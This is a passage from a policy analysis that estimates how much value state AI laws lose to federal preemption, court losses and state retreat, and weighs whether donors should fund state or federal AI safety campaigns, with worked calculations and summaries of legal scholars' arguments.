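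Both sides had asked for the court's order, which supports a more modest reading. Colorado Politics' *Colorado’s unprecedented AI law can’t be enforced yet, judge rules* (2026) reported that two drafts of a replacement were already circulating, one by the act's original sponsor. The final bill reflected the working group's recommendations, according to Mondaq's *Colorado AI Law In Flux*. Counting the case as a court loss would also wrongly raise the estimate for courts.

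Suppose there was a 60% chance that Colorado would have made the same rewrite with no lawsuit and no executive order. Before any federal action, the act was then worth 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 1, or 0.52 of its face value. The rewrite left it at 0.2, so federal pressure and the suit removed 62% of its expected value. If the chance was 90%, the act was worth 0.28 beforehand and the loss was 29%.

The 35% estimate is toward the low end of that range. A 35% discount would reduce a starting value of 52 units to 34, but only 20 remained. It would reduce the full 100 to 65. For a law that the state's governor dislikes, the estimator should spend more effort on the state's politics than on the federal threat.

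### A law protecting minors from chatbots

Consider a law that requires chatbot companies to tell minors they are talking to a machine, respond to signs of self-harm, and keep their bots from producing sexual or manipulative content for minors. Assume the content limits make up half the law's value.

| Outcome | Chance | Retained share |
|---|---|---|
| No loss | 58% | 1.0 |
| Federal children's law that caps state rules, by end of 2028 | 4% | 0.8 |
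| Federal children's law that lets stricter state rules stand | 10% | 1.1 |
| Moratorium or broad ceiling that covers the law | 2% | 0.3 |
| Court blocks the limits on content | 20% | 0.6 |
| State retreat | 1% | 0.5 |
| Federal override in 2029–2031 | 5% | 0.9 |

The discount is about 10%, close to the frontier law's, but it has a different source. Courts account for 8 of the 10 points.

Preemption through a children's bill has been a serious plan. In March 2026 the White House and House Republican leaders hoped to attach preemption to a package of online safety bills, according to PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption*. Leicht had explained that many Republicans who oppose preemption would like credit for a child safety law, and that Democrats find such a law hard to refuse. Congress has several bills it could use, including the five major federal proposals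 on chatbots that the Future of Privacy Forum lists.

But Democrats will write the next package, and their proposals generally treat federal rules as a floor. National Law Review puts children's online safety among the measures with the best odds of passing. The table therefore gives a 10% chance to a federal law that leaves stricter state rules alone and a 4% chance to one that caps them, half the 8% used earlier for preemption on some other AI subject. A federal law on the same subject would replace most of what it displaced, so the table sets the replaced share at 0.8. The 2% for a moratorium or broad ceiling allows for the chance that either would spare chatbot laws. Raising the 10% to 20% would lower the discount by only one point.

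States are unlikely to retreat. The State of AI Report notes that the president's order exempts state child safety laws, and Utah's chatbot bill kept moving in the weeks when the White House stopped the state's frontier AI bill. The exemption is no guarantee, since the Justice Department still criticized Minnesota's ban on AI tools that make fake nude images.

The 20% chance of a court loss is below the 30% for laws on model outputs in general, because the duties to identify the bot and respond to a crisis are safer in court, and courts give states more room to protect children. If a court blocked the content limits, which provide half the law's value, for four fifths of the horizon, 0.6 of that value would remain. If the legislature left those limits out, the chance of a court loss might fall to 5% and the discount to about 4%. But the law would do half as much, so leaving them out would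 be a poor trade unless the sponsor could replace them with something else of value.

### The cost of using one discount for every law

The three discounts average about 18%, but applying that figure to every state AI law will often rank the laws wrongly. Suppose a frontier law is worth 100 units before any discount and a discrimination act is worth 130. If both are discounted by 18%, the discrimination act ranks higher, 107 to 82. But the frontier law's own discount is 8% and the discrimination act's is 35%, so the frontier law should rank higher, 92 to 85.

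Reasonable ranges are 4% to 14% for the frontier law, 4% to 17% for the chatbot law and 20% to 50% for the discrimination act. The first two overlap, so the difference between 8% and 10% is too small to affect a decision, but the difference between 8% and 35% is large enough to change one.

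## Using the discount to choose between state and federal work

A donor can fund one of two campaigns that cost the same. The first would raise the chance that a state frontier law passes by 4 percentage points, and the law would be worth 100 units if nothing displaced it. The second would raise the chance that a federal frontier law passes by 0.5 percentage points, and that law would be worth 600 units. Before any discount, the state campaign is worth 0.04 × 100 = 4 units and the federal one 0.005 × 600 = 3. The 8% discount for a law like SB 53 lowers the state campaign to 3.68 units, so it is still the better choice. The two campaigns would be worth the same at a discount of 25%, since 4 × (1 − 0.25) = 3.

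Every current estimate of the discount for a frontier law is below that line. The estimate is about 15% using the credited share, about 18% for a copy of SB 53 in a Republican-led state, and only 20% with every input at its worst value. A copy of Colorado's 2024 act is above the line, at 35%. At that discount, the same 4 points would be worth 2.6 units, and the donor should pay for the federal campaign.

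But the federal campaign would be the better choice if it raised the chance of a federal law by 0.62 percentage points instead of 0.5, and nobody can forecast a campaign's effect on Congress to a tenth of a point. The next table changes one assumption at a time and keeps the discount at 8%.

| Assumption | State campaign | Federal campaign | Break-even discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 3.68 | 3.0 | 25% |
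| Even chance that federal enforcement is weak | 3.68 | 2.0 | 50% |
| Federal law replaces state laws worth 150 | 3.68 | 2.25 | 44% |
| Federal campaign adds a full point | 3.68 | 6.0 | None; federal always wins |
| State law is a fourth copy of SB 53 | 0.92 | 3.0 | None; federal always wins |

The last row assumes that one frontier law alone would be worth 100 units and that the three existing laws are worth 150 together. The second and third then added about 25 each, and a fourth copy would probably add no more than that. A value of 100 fits a state law that does something new.

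### What a federal law's value should include

The 600-unit estimate is for a federal agency that writes good rules and enforces them. In the earlier estimates, a weak federal rule was worth a third as much as a strong one, or 200 units. If the two are equally likely, the average is 400 units and a campaign is worth 2.0.

Federal enforcement may be weak. The Commerce Department's AI center, which would run much of the proposed system, began as the AI Safety Institute and has changed its name twice. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026), a law firm's client alert, predicts that the new Congress will ask how changes in the center's leadership and staff have affected its capacity and independence. The rules may also require too little. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that no existing law or current proposal requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate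 to the risks.

A federal statute is less likely to be undone than an executive order, because the obstacles that make it hard to pass also make it hard to repeal. Asterisk's *AI policy must fail gracefully* notes that the Trump administration rescinded President Biden's AI order in its first week, and argues that good policy has to work even when its authors' allies are out of power. A hostile administration can still understaff the office that enforces a statute, which is one reason to value the clause in H.R. 9925 that lets state attorneys general enforce the federal duties.

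If the federal law is a ceiling, its value should also be reduced by the value of the state laws it removes. Subtracting those 150 units leaves 450, so the federal campaign is worth 2.25.

The two campaigns also affect each other. *AI Federalism* (Bullock 2025) argues that cancelling state laws first lowers Congress's incentive to trade preemption for federal rules. State laws therefore give federal advocates something to bargain with. If passing a new one raised the chance of a strong federal law by one point, the state campaign would gain 0.04 × 0.01 × 600 = 0.24 units. If it raised the chance of a moratorium by one point instead, the campaign would lose about 0.04 units of the existing laws' value. Neither effect changes the choice, because the state campaign raises the chance of passing the law by only 4 points.

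### Defending the laws that exist

The donor could also pay to protect the state laws already in force. A moratorium would leave them with about 30% of their value, a loss of 105 units out of 150. Suppose it would also halve a 10% chance of a strong federal law, losing another 30 units. Reducing the chance of a moratorium by one percentage point would then be worth 1.35 units. Only two points of risk remain through 2028, so even eliminating that risk would be worth 2.7 units, less than the state campaign.

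Defense would have been the best choice in late June 2025, when a ban had roughly even odds. On the same figures, cutting its chance by 4 points would have been worth 5.4 units, more than either of the other campaigns. Defense is most valuable in the few weeks when a ban is inside a bill that is about to pass, and by then it is too late to start hiring.

That is a reason to keep a small staff ready, as the privacy group EPIC does. Broadband Breakfast reports that EPIC's director, Alan Butler, criticized the president's executive order the day after it was signed, and that the group responded to the White House framework on the day it came out and filed comments on the FTC's proposal. Keeping such a staff costs far less than a campaign to pass a law, so comparing the two at equal cost slightly understates the value of defense. For a chatbot law, the defense money should go mainly to lawyers,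 since courts account for 8 of the 10 points in its discount.

### Taking the state law on offer

The best-known case for state work is Peter Salib's *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many* (2025). Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, asks why people who believe in catastrophic AI risk keep opposing bills that address it, such as New York's RAISE Act and SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. Critics complained of vague terms, overstretched enforcers and costs that fall harder on small firms. Salib replies that nearly every law has these faults, so they are a reason to oppose a particular bill only if a better one is available.

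He thought none was. The administration opposed AI safety rules, and he expected a randomly chosen law that Congress might pass to be worse than what New York offered. Waiting also had a downside, because language models had gone from useless to elite programmers in four years. Supporting a state law gave up nothing, since Congress could still preempt state laws if bad ones multiplied.

Salib argued that the chance of a good federal law was close to zero, which makes any plausible discount irrelevant. That was a fair reading of the situation in June 2025, but it fits December 2026 less well, because a federal bill with real duties now exists and three states have frontier laws. His test still works, but someone using it to choose between copying SB 53 in a fourth state and campaigning to improve H.R. 9925 could now choose the federal campaign.

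Even so, the Obernolte–Trahan proposal is far from becoming law. WYSO's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026) reported in September that leaders of both parties had shown little interest in it. A reply to Kevin Frazier and Adam Thierer on the New York State Senate's site, *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn’t Cut States off*, calls the choice between one coherent federal law and a patchwork of state laws a false one, because the realistic alternative to state law is almost no lasting federal law.

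### The case for federal capacity

Charlie Bullock and Anton Leicht, who writes a newsletter on AI politics, start instead by asking who will be able to act if AI becomes dangerous. Bullock reasons that AI may have extremely serious national security consequences within ten years, and possibly within two. Serious regulation may then be necessary, and he argues that only the federal government has the staff, money and constitutional standing to do it. An agency can't learn this work in a few months, so he thinks Congress should start building one now.

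Winter and Bullock (2026) argue in *Radical Optionality* that hiring scarce experts, setting up secure testing and drafting flexible legal powers take years, so a government that waits until the danger is unmistakable will probably be too late for a proportionate response. They would avoid heavy rules for now and spend almost without limit on preparation, because they think a 5% chance of helping would justify the cost.

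The Commerce Department's action against Anthropic's Fable 5 model in June supports part of this. It relied on export controls designed for other purposes and gave the company no due process. Bullock expects that if Congress does nothing, the government will still regulate frontier models, but case by case and in growing secrecy.

The argument has two weak points. If the danger is two years away, an agency that needs years to become competent may not be ready in time, while SB 53 is already in force. And if almost any spending with a small chance of helping is worthwhile, that is true of state campaigns too, so the principle doesn't help a donor with a fixed budget choose between state and federal work.

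In reply to doubts about the current Commerce Department, Bullock argues that the legal framework would be ready for a later administration, or for this one if it changes its mind. That is plausible, but it makes the federal law's value depend heavily on events after 2028, so an estimate with a five-year horizon will include little of that value.

This dispute is about the 600 units, and whether capacity is worth more than the duties a statute imposes on companies, so it has almost nothing to do with the preemption discount. Congress can also build capacity without preempting state laws. The June draft would have authorized $100 million a year for the Commerce Department's AI center, and a spending bill could provide that kind of money without a preemption clause. Jones Walker's *AI After The Midterms* (2026) notes that the new Congress can fund agencies even though it can't easily set a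 new AI policy without the president. The president would have to sign a spending bill too, but Congress has to pass one every year.

Trying to strengthen a federal law may be better than trying to get one passed. The estimates above give an 18% chance that a replacement statute becomes law through 2028 whatever the donor does. If a campaign made that statute 5 percentage points more likely to be strong (worth 600 units) rather than weak (200), it would be worth 0.18 × 0.05 × 400 = 3.6 units, almost the same as the state campaign. The time to do this is now, while Representative Trahan is rewriting her bill. Senator Maria Cantwell, who is in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, has also published a framework with enforceable standards and pre-release audits, according to National Law Review.

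Leicht expects this window to close around late 2027, when presidential candidates start to want AI as a campaign issue and a compromise would take it away from them. He also warns, in *A Preemption Deal Worth Making*, that most regulation driven by public anger over jobs or child safety does little about frontier risk. An estimator should therefore use the chance that Congress passes a law on frontier risk, not the chance that it passes any AI law.

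### Federal rules in place of state ones

Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump administration, thinks state lawmaking is the risk. In *Be It Enacted*, a post in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he compares relying on dozens of legislatures to spinning a roulette wheel. He argues that even if their laws never conflict, their number and variety will limit the technology, and nobody knows whether the limits will be wise. He proposes permanent federal transparency rules, including a requirement that companies publish how they intend their models to behave. In return, for three years states could not pass laws aimed at AI developers on pricing, discrimination, disclosure or mental health.

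Ball mostly accepts the frontier laws as they stand. In *What's up with the States?*, he praised the drafting of SB 53 and the RAISE Act, and was much more alarmed by Nevada and Illinois laws against AI therapy, which he thought companies could not obey. He worried that later legislatures would turn the frontier laws' requirement that a company follow its own plan into detailed regulation. That may still happen, but so far the most prominent request to extend SB 53 has come from OpenAI.

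Frazier, a legal scholar who opposed the RAISE Act, gives a more technical reason. Farmers can build separate pens for California's pigs, he wrote on the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog, Notice & Comment, but a second training run to satisfy one state could cost a billion dollars. One state's training requirements therefore reach everyone. Alan Rozenshtein, who joined Ball in 2024 in calling for Congress to preempt all state AI regulation, adds a democratic objection. Salib quotes the two as saying that one state's view of the right trade-off "may not be representative of the country as a whole."

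Frazier's argument is strong against a law that makes companies retrain a model, but it has little force against the three frontier laws, which require no change to training. The objection about representation is harder to answer. Salib answers it only partly by pointing out that such laws let companies choose their own precautions. Because the objection is about who should decide, discounting state laws for the risk of preemption can't resolve it.

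### The states' own case

Utah legislator Doug Fiefia calls the states laboratories of democracy. They can try different approaches, and Congress can copy what works. Keith reports that Utah lawmakers are now considering whether to require audits, and how to avoid a conflict of interest when a company picks and pays its own auditor. Daniel Cochrane of the conservative Institute for Family Studies told NPR that red states in particular have held AI companies to account while Congress "fiddled".

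Bullock describes how cities regulated electricity first, states took over from 1907, and Congress stepped in only in 1935, after courts had struck down state rules on sales across state lines. Nobody in the 1880s could have said how to divide authority between the states and Congress. He finds the same pattern in aviation, railroads and the internet, and concludes that Congress should preempt narrow categories of state law once it knows how it wants to regulate them.

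The difficulty is that state experiments may take too long. Electricity took half a century to sort out, and Bullock himself thinks AI could transform national security within ten years. Experiments also teach little if they are all alike, and most of the frontier laws' requirements are similar. The exception is Illinois's audit, which won't have results before 2028. Fiefia's argument is much stronger for chatbots and hiring tools, where state rules differ. The industry responds that these differences may drive some services out of a state.

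### Where the discount is in dispute

Two of these disagreements change the discount. One is over how much state law a broad federal ceiling would displace. Out of Control's *A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference* argues that Bullock overlooked the word "model" in the June draft. On this reading, the draft covered only work on the model itself and would have left most state laws in place, because they regulate products built on models. Bullock expects judges to read the draft more broadly.

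A discrimination act would lose about 70% of its value under the June draft if Bullock is right, and very little if his critic is right. With a 2% chance that such a draft becomes law, their disagreement changes a 35% discount by 1.4 points. If a similar bill had even odds of passing, the disagreement would change the discount by 35 points.

The other disagreement is about the value of the state laws that a ceiling would prevent. The estimate for a frontier law valued them at 20 units. Fiefia and Bullock would put them higher. If they were worth 100 units, a ceiling in 2028 would leave 84 of 200 units instead of 84 of 120, and the discount would rise from 8% to 11% or 12%, still less than half the break-even figure. Ball fears these laws and would give them a negative value. At minus 20 units, the ceiling would leave 84 units where there would otherwise have been 80, so preemption would be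 a small gain.
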